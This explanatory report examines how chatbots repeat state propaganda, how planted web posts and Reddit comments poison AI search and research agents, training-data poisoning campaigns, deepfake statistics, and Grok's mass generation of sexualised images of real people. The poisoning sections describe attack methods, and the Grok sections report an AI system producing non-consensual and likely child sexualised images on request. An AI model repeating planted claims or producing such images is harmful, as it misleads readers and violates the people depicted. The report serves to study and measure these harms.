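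Two tests from July 2026 are more informative. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots on ten pro-China claims and left the malign prompts out of their headline figures. The chatbots repeated the claims in 24% of English answers and 33% of Mandarin ones. They repeated claims about Taiwan more often (35%) than claims about the West (20%), which fits the data-void explanation, since international media report less on Taiwanese politics. The results for individual chatbots are much less reliable because each gave only 20 answers per language. Meta AI's rates of 10% in English and 25% in Mandarin represent two and five false answers.

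NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran, asking one neutral and one leading question about each. The chatbots debunked the claim in about three-quarters of their answers. To count as a debunk, an answer had to start correctly, analyse the claim accurately and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on one claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France because it presented the story as a magazine report and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph.

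| Test | Questions | Answers | Share repeating the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Neutral, leading and malign | 450 | 33.55% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Neutral | 416 | 5% |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026, English | Neutral and leading | 220 | 24% |
| Lin and Blachez, July 2026, Mandarin | Neutral and leading | 220 | 33% |
| NPR, July 2026 | Neutral and leading | 180 | About 25%, including partly wrong answers |

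NPR also entered the same questions into ordinary search engines, which gives a useful baseline because many people would otherwise have used one. A search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. By a comparable standard, under which a chatbot failed only if its answer did not challenge the claim at all, chatbots failed less often than search engines. AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the claims, while Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. However, Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 answers because it showed no summary for most of the 30 questions.

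Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use and that many of the "failed" answers contained helpful context and links. The first objection is fair because all these audits measure how chatbots respond to questions about known falsehoods, and none measures how often people ask such questions.

### What one planted page can prove

In 2026 several planted claims reached AI answers within days or weeks. One was a hot-dog ranking invented by BBC reporter Thomas Germain. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Germain wrote the page in 20 minutes, and ChatGPT and Google's AI tools repeated it, but Claude did not. The topic had almost no search interest, according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, so Germain had in effect created a data void and filled it.

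In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes summaries above search results, stated that Donald Trump and Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026), it cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. The story was linked to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum where people post absurd falsehoods for AI systems to pick up. Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes WKNA49 as an official news channel, whereas the database says only that its article was false, so it is unclear whether the site was fooled or knowingly published the falsehood. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said that someone had "deliberately tricked" Search Assist.

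The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data" without specifying which. Poisoned input retrieved from the web is much more likely, because the summary cited web pages and the incident is dated 25 June, less than three weeks after 7 June, the date of death given in the false story.

A success like this shows that one product repeated one false claim, for one query, on one day, and that an attacker needs no special access. It doesn't give a success rate, because nobody counts the planted claims that fail. Members of r/poisonai have also claimed that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup, and most such posts never make the news. But planted claims about duller subjects may succeed without anyone noticing.

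A false answer does not show that anyone believed it. In the search that Futurism reported, the user typed "when did trump die of rabies", and a person who asks that has probably already seen the story.

### Measuring poisoned retrieval in the laboratory

Laboratory tests can supply the missing success rate, because the researchers know how many planted texts they used. A planted text has to pass two steps:

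share of answers affected = share of searches that retrieve the text × share of those in which the model repeats its claim

If a search found a planted page for 10% of relevant questions, and the model repeated the claim in 60% of those cases, 6% of answers would be false.

PoisonedRAG, published in 2024, was an early measurement of how often a system both retrieves planted text and repeats its claims. The researchers added five false texts for each target question to a collection of millions of documents, and the system then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. They chose the questions in advance and wrote the texts to match, and the collection had no moderators and none of the ranking signals that a commercial search engine uses. The 90% figure therefore applies to an attacker who knows what people will ask and can get the texts into the collection.

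In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Hal Triedman, Tingwei Zhang and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell University tested newer systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, these agents cited sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit and Wikipedia, in roughly half of all queries. These sites made up nearly a quarter of all citations.

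The team altered copies of Reddit comments as the agents retrieved them, without posting anything online, and found that as few as 13 added words could change a recommendation. In one case an agent recommended a restaurant in Austin because of one sentence at the end of a comment, and linked to the thread as its source.

This design mainly measures the second step. On the live site, moderators might delete the comment, or other users might contradict it. Reddit says that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years, but Zhang doubts that moderators could tell a short planted recommendation from an honest one. Restaurant tips are an easy target because the agent has no established fact to check them against, so the 13-word result does not show that one comment could persuade an agent that a president had died.

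### Organised campaigns and trained models

The Reddit forum r/poisonai started in January 2026, and its members want to show how readily AI systems present nonsense as fact. It had about 45,000 subscribers by the summer, and AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* puts the figure at 46,000. Subscribers may only read the jokes, so neither number measures how many people write false posts.

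Poison Fountain, which also appeared in January 2026, is more hostile. Its organisers want to damage AI models and ask website owners to help feed faulty training data to AI companies' crawlers. The number of participating sites is not publicly known. Some marketing firms sell brand mentions on Reddit that they expect AI search tools to pick up, and 404 Media reports that one health forum banned all discussion of peptides because sellers had flooded the forum.

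No published study has measured an effect of r/poisonai or Poison Fountain on a trained model. The DuckDuckGo case does not demonstrate one, since retrieval can explain it. A fair test would use a model trained after January 2026, with search switched off, and compare its answers about claims found only in the campaign's material with its answers about claims that were never published.

The experiments in which 250 documents planted a hidden behaviour do not settle the matter either, because those documents all taught the model the same thing, whereas each r/poisonai joke makes a different claim. A developer can also easily exclude a single forum, but material spread over many unrelated sites, as Poison Fountain intends, would be harder to remove.

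Some developers already filter known propaganda out of their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes a model trained without pages from the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions. But blocking a domain does not catch every copy of its claims. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda pages, which gives the network's claims a second route into training data.

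The closest evidence of an effect through training concerns ordinary state media. Lin and Blachez cite a 2026 study in Nature, which found that almost a quarter of the content about Chinese political leaders and institutions in a widely used open training dataset overlapped substantially with wording that the Chinese state had coordinated across its media. NPR adds that models gave more favourable answers about China's government when the researchers asked in Chinese than in English, and that the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. These governments control much of the text published in their languages, while neither a Reddit forum nor the Pravda network has such control in English.

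## How many deepfakes are being made, and how are they counted?

No one knows how many deepfakes exist, because people make many of them in private and nothing reliably marks the ones they post. Published figures for a single year range from under a hundred to several million, mostly because they measure different things. The best-known figure, 8 million deepfakes shared in 2025, was a projection that the UK government later repeated as fact.

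### Four ways to count deepfakes

Researchers can count deepfakes by searching for them. Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, analysed 231 confirmed deepfakes from social media around the 2024 US election. The security company Recorded Future (2024) identified 82 deepfakes of public figures over a year. TRT World's *AI and deepfakes* (2024) reports at least 95,820 deepfake videos found online in 2023. Searches miss private messages, deleted posts and any fake so convincing that nobody questioned it. The total also depends on how hard people look, so a rise between years may only mean that more people were searching.

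Other organisations collect incidents from the news. Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, keeps a list that includes a fake video of the destruction of the Al-Aqsa Mosque and a small company's loss of $300,000 to a cloned voice of a chief executive. *Deepfake Statistics 2026* (Khalil, 2025), a page that the security company DeepStrike updated in November 2026, reports that Resemble AI identified 821 attacks with at least 15,736 victims in 1,760 news reports from the first half of 2026. These lists leave out incidents that victims don't disclose or that journalists consider too ordinary to report.

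An incident can also be any size. The OECD's incident monitor, which draws on press reports, has two entries with the same date for a single episode in which the chatbot Grok produced millions of images: *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) and *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026). The episode would add two to a count of entries but three million to a count of images. Resemble AI linked 3.46 million files to its 821 attacks, and one tool produced much of that total. The tool was probably Grok, in which case most of the total is an estimate that people outside Resemble AI scaled up from a sample, rather than a count of files.

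Companies that verify identities or monitor phone calls count the fraud attempts they detect. According to Khalil, the identity company Entrust ran more than a billion checks and found deepfakes in one in five biometric fraud attempts (attempts to cheat a check of someone's face or other physical features). This is a share of the biometric fraud attempts Entrust detected, not of all users or all frauds. It leaves out attacks on companies that don't use Entrust and any deepfake that fooled its system. The share can also rise without any more deepfakes. If 20 of 100 attempts use a deepfake and criminals then abandon half of the other 80, the share rises from 20% to 33%.

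Researchers can take a random sample from a defined set, such as every image a chatbot posted in a given week, classify the sampled images, and scale up the result. This gives an estimate of prevalence with a margin of error, which searches, news reports and fraud logs cannot provide. The estimate excludes everything outside the set, including images people made in a private app, and someone still has to decide what each sampled image shows.

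### Where the figure of 8 million comes from

The earliest traceable source for the figure of 500,000 deepfakes in 2023 is a Reuters story from May of that year, which Inquirer News ran in the Philippines as *Deepfaking it* (2023). DeepMedia, a company developing detection tools, estimated that people would share about 500,000 video and voice deepfakes on social media worldwide in 2023. The estimate was largely a forecast, since seven months of the year remained, and it excluded still images, which make up all of the Grok figures below.

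The 8 million seems to come from simple multiplication. In slides from November 2023, *Empowering Research with AI-Driven Media Forensics and Detection*, DeepMedia claimed that the number of deepfakes doubled every three to six months. Proofly's *The Emerging Threat Landscape* links the 8 million to DeepMedia's 500,000 and a doubling every six months. Two years contain four such doublings:

500,000 × 2^4 = 8,000,000

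Doubling every three months, the other end of DeepMedia's range, would have given 128 million. Proofly is a weak source, but the arithmetic fits exactly, and no other explanation has a published method.

The UK government then gave the figure its authority by repeating it in two case studies. The earlier one, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, gave "a projected eight million" for 2025. In February 2026, *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* reported the same number as the total people had shared in 2025, no longer as a projection. Neither case study cites a count to support the number.

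Others credited the number to DeepStrike. Writing in Fortune (2025), the computer scientist Siwei Lyu attributed both figures to the company and put annual growth at nearly 900%. Khalil now says DeepStrike had only repeated the UK government's estimate. He also points out that the two figures imply a fourfold rise each year, or growth of 300%. Annual growth of 900% would be a tenfold rise, resulting in 50 million deepfakes in 2025.

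So the second figure and most of the first were projections. The true number for 2025 could be much higher or lower than 8 million, especially if it includes still images.

### How small numbers produce large percentages

Security companies often report growth without the starting number:

growth = (new count − old count) ÷ old count

If a company detects 10 deepfakes one year and 310 the next, growth is 3,000%, but the same increase of 300 from a starting count of 100,000 is growth of 0.3%. An older version of DeepStrike's page, copied on Longterm Wiki, gives a 3,000% rise in fraud attempts for 2023, and CSIS's *Crossing the Deepfake Rubicon* (2024) mentions a 700% rise in AI-enabled financial fraud in the same year. Without the original counts, neither percentage shows how common the fraud had become.

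Deepfakes can multiply and still make up a small share of all fraud. Pindrop, which monitors calls to customer service centres, reported that deepfake activity rose 680% in 2024 while fraud attempts rose 26%. If 100 of 10,000 fraud attempts had used a deepfake the year before, 780 of 12,600 would have done so in 2024. That would be a serious increase, but only from 1% to about 6% of attempts. Better detection could also explain part of the rise, since a company that starts looking for cloned voices will find some that it would previously have missed.

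### Grok's images on X

The most closely studied case began in December 2025 on X, the social network owned by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Any user could reply to a photo and ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter it, and the result appeared publicly in the same thread. Previously, someone making a sexual deepfake had to find a tool, generate the image and post it somewhere else.

In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported for The New York Times that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. From 31 December to 8 January, it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many. These totals came from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and they include all images, not only sexualized ones.

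To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January. One model identified images containing women and the other judged whether an image was sexual. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the images, or 1.8 million over the nine days, were sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, randomly sampled 20,000 Grok-generated images from the eleven days ending on 8 January and classified them with the help of an AI tool. It found 12,995 sexualised images, or 65% of the sample, and from this estimated that 3,002,712 of the roughly 4.6 million images generated in that period were sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports these results.

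#### Why the two estimates differ

The two extra days explain little of the difference, because they added only about 0.2 million images. The definitions differ much more. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, whereas CCDH counted images of anyone. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH included any photorealistic image of a person in a sexual position, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids.

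A third dataset gives a rough idea of how much the restriction to women matters. Bouchaud (2026) analysed 20,000 Grok images from 25 December to 1 January in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. In 53% of them someone was wearing minimal clothing, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. If 81% of CCDH's sexualised images also showed women, counting only women would lower its figure from 65% to about 53% of all images, closing half the gap with the newspaper's 41%. The rest of the gap probably reflects the newspaper's stricter standard and differences between the AI models.

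Neither estimate is a count of deepfakes. CCDH did not look at users' requests, so its total includes images of people Grok invented from text descriptions and images users requested of themselves. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that CCDH did not say how many images lacked the subject's consent. One of the OECD entries still describes all three million as non-consensual.

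Estimates of the rate varied even more. CCDH's total works out at about 190 sexualised images a minute. The researcher Genevieve Oh monitored Grok's account for 24 hours and found roughly 6,700 an hour, or 112 a minute, according to Fortune (2026). Copyleaks, an AI detection company, estimated one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December, the day the surge began, but its estimate was deliberately cautious and covered only the images it observed. The news site Indicator misreported Oh's hourly figure of 6,700 as the total for the whole day, which is 24 times too low.

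#### Sampling error in the count of children

CCDH's sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Each sampled image stands for about 231 on X, which gives the published estimate of 23,338. A different random sample would have produced a somewhat different number. The usual formula for the margin is

95% range = p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share found in the sample and n is the sample size. With p at 0.505% and n at 20,000, the range is 0.407% to 0.603%, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images. For sexualised images of all ages, the formula gives a margin of only about 30,000 either side of 3 million.

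Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that "at least" 23,000 such images appeared on X, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, not the minimum. She also calls them child sexual abuse material, whereas CCDH counted sexualised images of people who were likely to be children, which may not all meet a legal definition of abuse material.

#### Correcting for classifier error

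The formula for the margin assumes that every image has the right label. Of the 20,000 images, about 19,900 were not labelled as sexualised images of children. If an AI tool wrongly flagged just 0.2% of such images, it would produce about 40 false alarms, or two-fifths of the 101. The formula for errors by AI judges in poisoning experiments, solved for the true rate, corrects for such mistakes:

true share = (measured share − f) ÷ (s − f)

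As before, s is the share of real cases that the tool recognises and f the share of other images that it wrongly flags. Suppose the tool recognises 90% of real cases. The estimate for the whole of X then depends almost entirely on f:

| Share of other images wrongly flagged (f) | Corrected share | Estimated images on X |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56% | 25,900 |
| 0.2% | 0.34% | 15,700 |
| 0.5% | 0.006% | 260 |

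These error rates are hypothetical. The overall figure of 65% is much less sensitive to such errors. If the tool missed 5% of sexualised images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the corrected share would be 67%.

Measuring f precisely enough is also difficult. If a tool made two mistakes on 1,000 test images, the best estimate of f would be 0.2%, but the true value could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%. At the upper end, false alarms alone could produce more than 101 hits. Having a person check every flagged image is easier, because it removes the false alarms without requiring an estimate of f.

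Bouchaud used Google's Gemini model to flag images in his own sample that showed someone who looked 18 or younger. It flagged 2%, or about 400 images. Examining them by hand, he identified 30 that showed young women or girls in minimal clothing. That is 0.15% of his sample, less than a third of CCDH's share, and the gap is too wide for sampling error to explain. Most of his images date from before the surge, and his narrower definition left out boys and fully dressed children in sexual poses. If 0.15% had held throughout CCDH's eleven days, Grok would have posted about 6,900 such images. The total was therefore probably in the thousands or low tens of thousands.

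### Grok after X's restrictions

Around 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users. About five days later it announced that the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly stopped putting women in bikinis, but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. These restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website.

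The best before-and-after comparison is in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half in late December to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. Because the same group made both measurements, this is stronger evidence of a real fall than a comparison between different teams' figures. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions, because regulators in several countries had begun investigations, the novelty may have worn off, and the users had changed. Verified accounts made 22% of the images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards.

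The most careful count is in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, for which Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected 2,039,067 public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026. X had turned down their request for research access, so they used ten accounts to load Grok's most recent replies at random times of day. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the images were still available in 50,041.

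The researchers looked for conversations where a user explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced it. An AI model, Qwen3.5, flagged 2,643 conversations. One researcher read all 2,643 and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the 50,041 conversations. Because 42% of the model's flags were wrong, the estimated prevalence would have been 5.3% without this check.

In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture and so may have consented. The published range runs from 2.94% without those cases to 3.05% with them, so it reflects uncertainty about consent and is not a margin of error. Sampling error adds about 0.15 percentage points either way, or more in practice, because the cases were not independent, with nine users accounting for a fifth of them.

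The number of missed cases is a bigger uncertainty. To test the model, three of the researchers labelled 100 flagged conversations and 100 unflagged ones. The model recognised 98.3% of the images they judged to be real cases, which means it missed about one. Fontana and colleagues conclude that they missed few cases, but the test underrepresented unflagged conversations, which made up half of the test and 95% of the full dataset. One miss per 100 unflagged conversations would mean about 470 missed cases among all 47,398, which would raise the prevalence to 4%. A single miss in the test is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, which would raise the prevalence to around 8%.

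#### Why January and March can't be compared

| Source | Period | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December–1 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| CCDH | 29 December–8 January | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% of images |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Images of people in minimal clothing | Below 10% of images |
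| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February–27 March | Conversations in which Grok sexualised a real person on request | 2.94–3.05% of conversations with an image |

CCDH and Fontana and colleagues counted different things, so the difference between CCDH's 65% and the later 3% can't be read as a 95% fall. CCDH counts an image of an invented woman in a swimsuit, for example, but Fontana and colleagues do not. All of the later data dates from after the restrictions, so there is no earlier figure that uses the same definition. Fontana and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the prevalence rose, fell or stayed the same. Someone could find out by applying their rules to a sample of images from early January, if enough of those images still exist.

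A share also doesn't measure the total. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in late December asked for an image. In February and March, Grok generated an image in only 2.5% of the sampled conversations. The first figure counts requests and the second counts generated images, but the difference is large enough to suggest that people were using Grok's public account far less for pictures. If so, the number of sexualised images probably fell more than their share did.

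Some of the activity may have moved out of view. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child sexual abuse material, found that people had used Grok's standalone app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator. A sample of public posts on X would not include those images. In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that sexualised videos made with xAI's Grok Imagine were still available.

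### Money lost to deepfake fraud

Resemble AI's list for 2025 contains 1,567 incidents with documented fraud losses of more than $1.28 billion. More than 80% of the incidents had no disclosed loss, so at most about 313 account for the whole sum, an average of over $4 million each. Khalil warns against treating such an average as the typical cost of a deepfake. A few very large cases can dominate the total, and journalists are more likely to hear about a company that lost millions than a grandparent who lost $2,000.

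The consultancy Deloitte predicts that fraud involving generative AI will cost $40 billion a year in the United States by 2027, according to the older DeepStrike page on Longterm Wiki. That is about 31 times the documented worldwide losses for 2025, so reported losses would have to grow more than fivefold a year for two years to match the forecast.

The two figures cover different things. Deloitte's category includes scams that use AI-written messages and no fake voice or face, and its forecast of total losses is meant to include unreported ones. If every incident on Resemble AI's list had cost as much as the average one with a known loss, the total would be at least $6.4 billion, less than a sixth of Deloitte's $40 billion forecast. That assumption is generous, because many of the incidents involved harassment or politics and probably cost nobody any money. Most of the $40 billion would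 therefore have to come from frauds that never reach the news or that involve no deepfake. Both are plausible, but the list of incidents cannot confirm either.

Financial loss is also a poor measure of harm in some of the worst cases. Of the 821 attacks Resemble AI recorded in the first half of 2026, 137 involved non-consensual sexual images of adults or children, which can do lasting damage without costing the victim any money.

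### Counting victims

The number of files is a poor guide to the number of victims. According to academic research cited by Conger and colleagues, the forum Mr. Deepfakes, which closed in 2025, hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, or about 11 videos per person. In the Grok data from February and March, 86% of the confirmed conversations targeted a single person each, and 81% of the targets appeared to be women. The AI model classed 23% of the targets as private individuals, but it assigned people to the right category only 52% of the time. Many of its errors confused private individuals with content creators, so the true share could be noticeably different.

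Incident lists almost certainly miss most victims. In the ten-country survey on non-consensual AI-made intimate images, 2.2% of respondents, about 350 people, said they were victims. In a country with 50 million adults, 2.2% would be 1.1 million people. By comparison, Resemble AI documented 15,736 victims of every kind of deepfake in six months of worldwide news.

Surveys also have a false-alarm problem. If 1% of people who had never been victims misread the question or ticked the wrong box, they would account for nearly half of the 2.2%. Some victims will also answer no because they don't know the images exist. Even if the true rate were a tenth of the survey's, that country of 50 million would still have 110,000 victims.

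The Internet Watch Foundation (2026) counts the child sexual abuse material its analysts handle directly, rather than estimating a total from a sample. Its counts therefore include only what the analysts find or what others report to them. AI-generated items are still a comparatively small share of the total, but their volume and severity have risen steeply since the charity first reported on them in October 2023. The most realistic fakes are also hard to count, because analysts often cannot distinguish them from photographs of real abuse.

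## How well can people, detectors and chatbots tell deepfakes from real media?

In most published experiments, people are only slightly better than chance at telling deepfakes from real media. The best commercial detectors do far better on images, but most free ones do not, and chatbots miss most AI-made videos that have no visible watermark. The reliability of any verdict also depends on how common fakes are in the material someone is checking.

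### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

A detector can miss a fake or flag something real, so researchers report two figures:

sensitivity = fakes flagged as fake ÷ all fakes

specificity = real items passed as real ÷ all real items

In the corrections to the Grok counts, s was the sensitivity and f was 1 minus the specificity.

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and 1% of 10,000 uploads are fake. It flags 90 of the 100 fakes, but also 990 of the 9,900 real items. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged items, or about 8%, are fake. In general, if p is the share of all items that are fake,

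share of flagged items that are fake = sensitivity × p ÷ (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If half the items were fake, about 90% of the same detector's flags would be correct. That share of fakes may be realistic for a fact-checker who looks only at suspicious posts. If only 1% were fake, the detector's specificity would have to reach 99.1% for even half of its flags to be correct.

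*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) applies this formula to human viewers. If viewers only guess, both figures are 50% and the formula reduces to p, so a video they call fake is no more likely to be fake than any other.

Most detectors give each item a score and flag everything above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed fakes. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For example, if two fakes score 0.9 and 0.4 and two real photos score 0.5 and 0.1, the fake scores higher in three of the four pairs of a fake and a real photo, so the AUC is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the threshold were set at 0.95, even though the detector would then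 miss both fakes.

### How well people do

The largest review is by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. They combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these averages:

| Medium | Average accuracy | Uncertainty range | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38–83% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 48–67% | 26 |
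| Images | 53.2% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37–66% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 49–62% | 67 |

The ranges overlap too much to tell from the table which medium is easiest to judge. Diel and colleagues describe performance as at chance level because the overall range includes 50%. In *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) combined 36 studies of still faces, with 13,197 participants, and found an average accuracy of 56.1%, which they could distinguish from chance. The two teams disagree about whether people do better than guessing, but both found average accuracy about 6 percentage points above chance.

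Training seems to help a little. Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1% (range 55% to 74%) in experiments that tried to improve detection. Those experiments included help from AI tools and exaggerated versions of the fakes' flaws as well as practice with feedback, so the figure doesn't measure training alone. Stockner and colleagues found 62.2% in similar experiments. Both figures compare different experiments, which may also have differed in how hard the fakes were to detect. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025) reviewed 40 studies in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection* and judged the results of such efforts mixed.

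#### People against machines

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested people and algorithms on the same faces and videos. In the first experiment, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them fake. They judged 67% of the real faces to be real, but also 69% of the fake ones, so their accuracy was 49%. An algorithm got 97% right. In the second experiment, 1,901 students watched 70 ten-second videos and got 63% right, while the better of two algorithms got 49%. It flagged 83% of the fake videos as fake, but also 86% of the real ones.

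The reversal probably comes more from the choice of algorithms than from any general difference between images and videos. The researchers chose an algorithm for the faces that was already known to work on that type of generator, but deliberately chose algorithms for the videos that had been trained on other material.

The stimuli also came from long before the current generators: the faces were made with StyleGAN2, and the videos came from a dataset released in 2020. Many studies in the reviews have the same problem, since Diel and colleagues stopped searching for studies in October 2024 and Somoray and colleagues in December 2023.

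#### Current video generators

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, had an AI model describe 271 real clips of one person speaking, then generated matching fakes with seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 students judged silent five-second clips from this collection and two older ones. They recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the older collections. Their accuracy on real clips was about the same for all three collections (76.0% for the new one).

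The students labelled 52.6% of the fake clips as fake but only 24.0% of the real ones, so they were not guessing. The researchers call the 52.6% near chance, but the students' average accuracy across the two kinds of clip was 64.3%, which is better than in most of the older studies. Sound and longer clips might have helped them do better. Still, if 1% of the videos in someone's feed were fake, and that person judged them as well as these students did, only about 2% of the videos they called fake would actually be fake.

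Detection rates varied widely between generators. Students caught about three-quarters of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6, but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 made from the first frame of a real clip. They called nearly as many real clips fake (24.0%), so they could not distinguish these LTX videos from real footage. Grok Imagine has a higher quality rating than LTX in a public ranking, so such ratings are a poor guide to how well a fake deceives people.

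All of these participants knew they were looking for fakes. Lewis and colleagues showed some of their 1,093 British participants five videos of the actor Tom Cruise without warning them that one was a deepfake. Of this group, 32.9% noticed something out of the ordinary, compared with 34.1% of those who saw only genuine videos.

Another group learned beforehand that at least one video was fake, and 21.6% picked only the deepfake. Nearly half of the group chose more than one video, which was automatically counted as incorrect. Of those who chose a single video, roughly two in five were right, compared with the 20% expected from choosing one at random. The warned viewers therefore had some ability to detect the fake, although the experiment used only one deepfake, a high-quality one made by a visual-effects artist.

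### Automated detectors

Detectors do very well on test collections built by researchers. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* that these results are a poor guide to how well detectors work on fakes in circulation. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, mostly on social media or through a free checking service. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Human analysts labelled each item by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation.

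The researchers tested nine free detectors, three for each medium, and reported that the average AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images compared with the original tests. However, their published scores for the three video detectors imply a fall of about 41%. These percentages understate the failure because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The image detectors' average AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.54, so they lost about 92% of their advantage over guessing.

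Commercial detectors did better, with the best reaching an accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure is probably too high, because when the analysts could not tell from a clip's source whether it was real, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. The collection may also be harder to classify than ordinary media, because people tend to submit items they cannot judge themselves.

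Part of the commercial detectors' advantage seems to come from better training data. After Chandra and colleagues trained the free detectors on 60% of the new collection, the best ones reached 75% accuracy on the remaining video and 86% on the remaining audio. Even after retraining, background music, which people often add to deepfakes, lowered the audio detectors' accuracy by about 18%.

#### Newer fakes

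Two years later, free detectors have the same problem with newer generators. Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on another collection of face manipulations, but only from 0.44 to 0.70 on new videos in which AI had generated the whole scene. One detector had an AUC of 0.93 on videos from Wan 2.2 but 0.27 on those from Google's Veo 3.1. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the detector usually gave real clips higher fakeness scores than the Veo clips.

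The researchers then retrained the best detector on videos from a single free generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5. Its AUC on Veo 3.1 rose from 0.77 to 0.96, although it had not been trained on any Veo videos. This suggests that outdated training data caused much of the failure. But retraining on LTX videos instead lowered the average AUC, so training on videos from a recent generator does not always help.

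People and detectors also differ in which fakes they find difficult to identify. Students could not distinguish the LTX videos from real clips, but these videos were among the easier ones for several detectors, with AUCs of about 0.8. Using both people and detectors might therefore catch more fakes than using either alone, though the researchers did not test this.

Commercial tools have a clearer lead on images. In *VendorBench-100*, Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) ran 36 systems on the same 100 images, chosen to be difficult. Most were small and heavily compressed, and 79 were fake. Calling every image fake would therefore have been 79% accurate, more accurate than all but three of the systems. The table shows all five commercial tools, the free detector with the highest AUC and four of the seven chatbot models.

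| System | Type | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7% | 85.7% | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5% | 90.5% | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | Commercial | 35.4% | 100% | 0.92 |
| Hive | Commercial | 30.4% | 100% | 0.90 |
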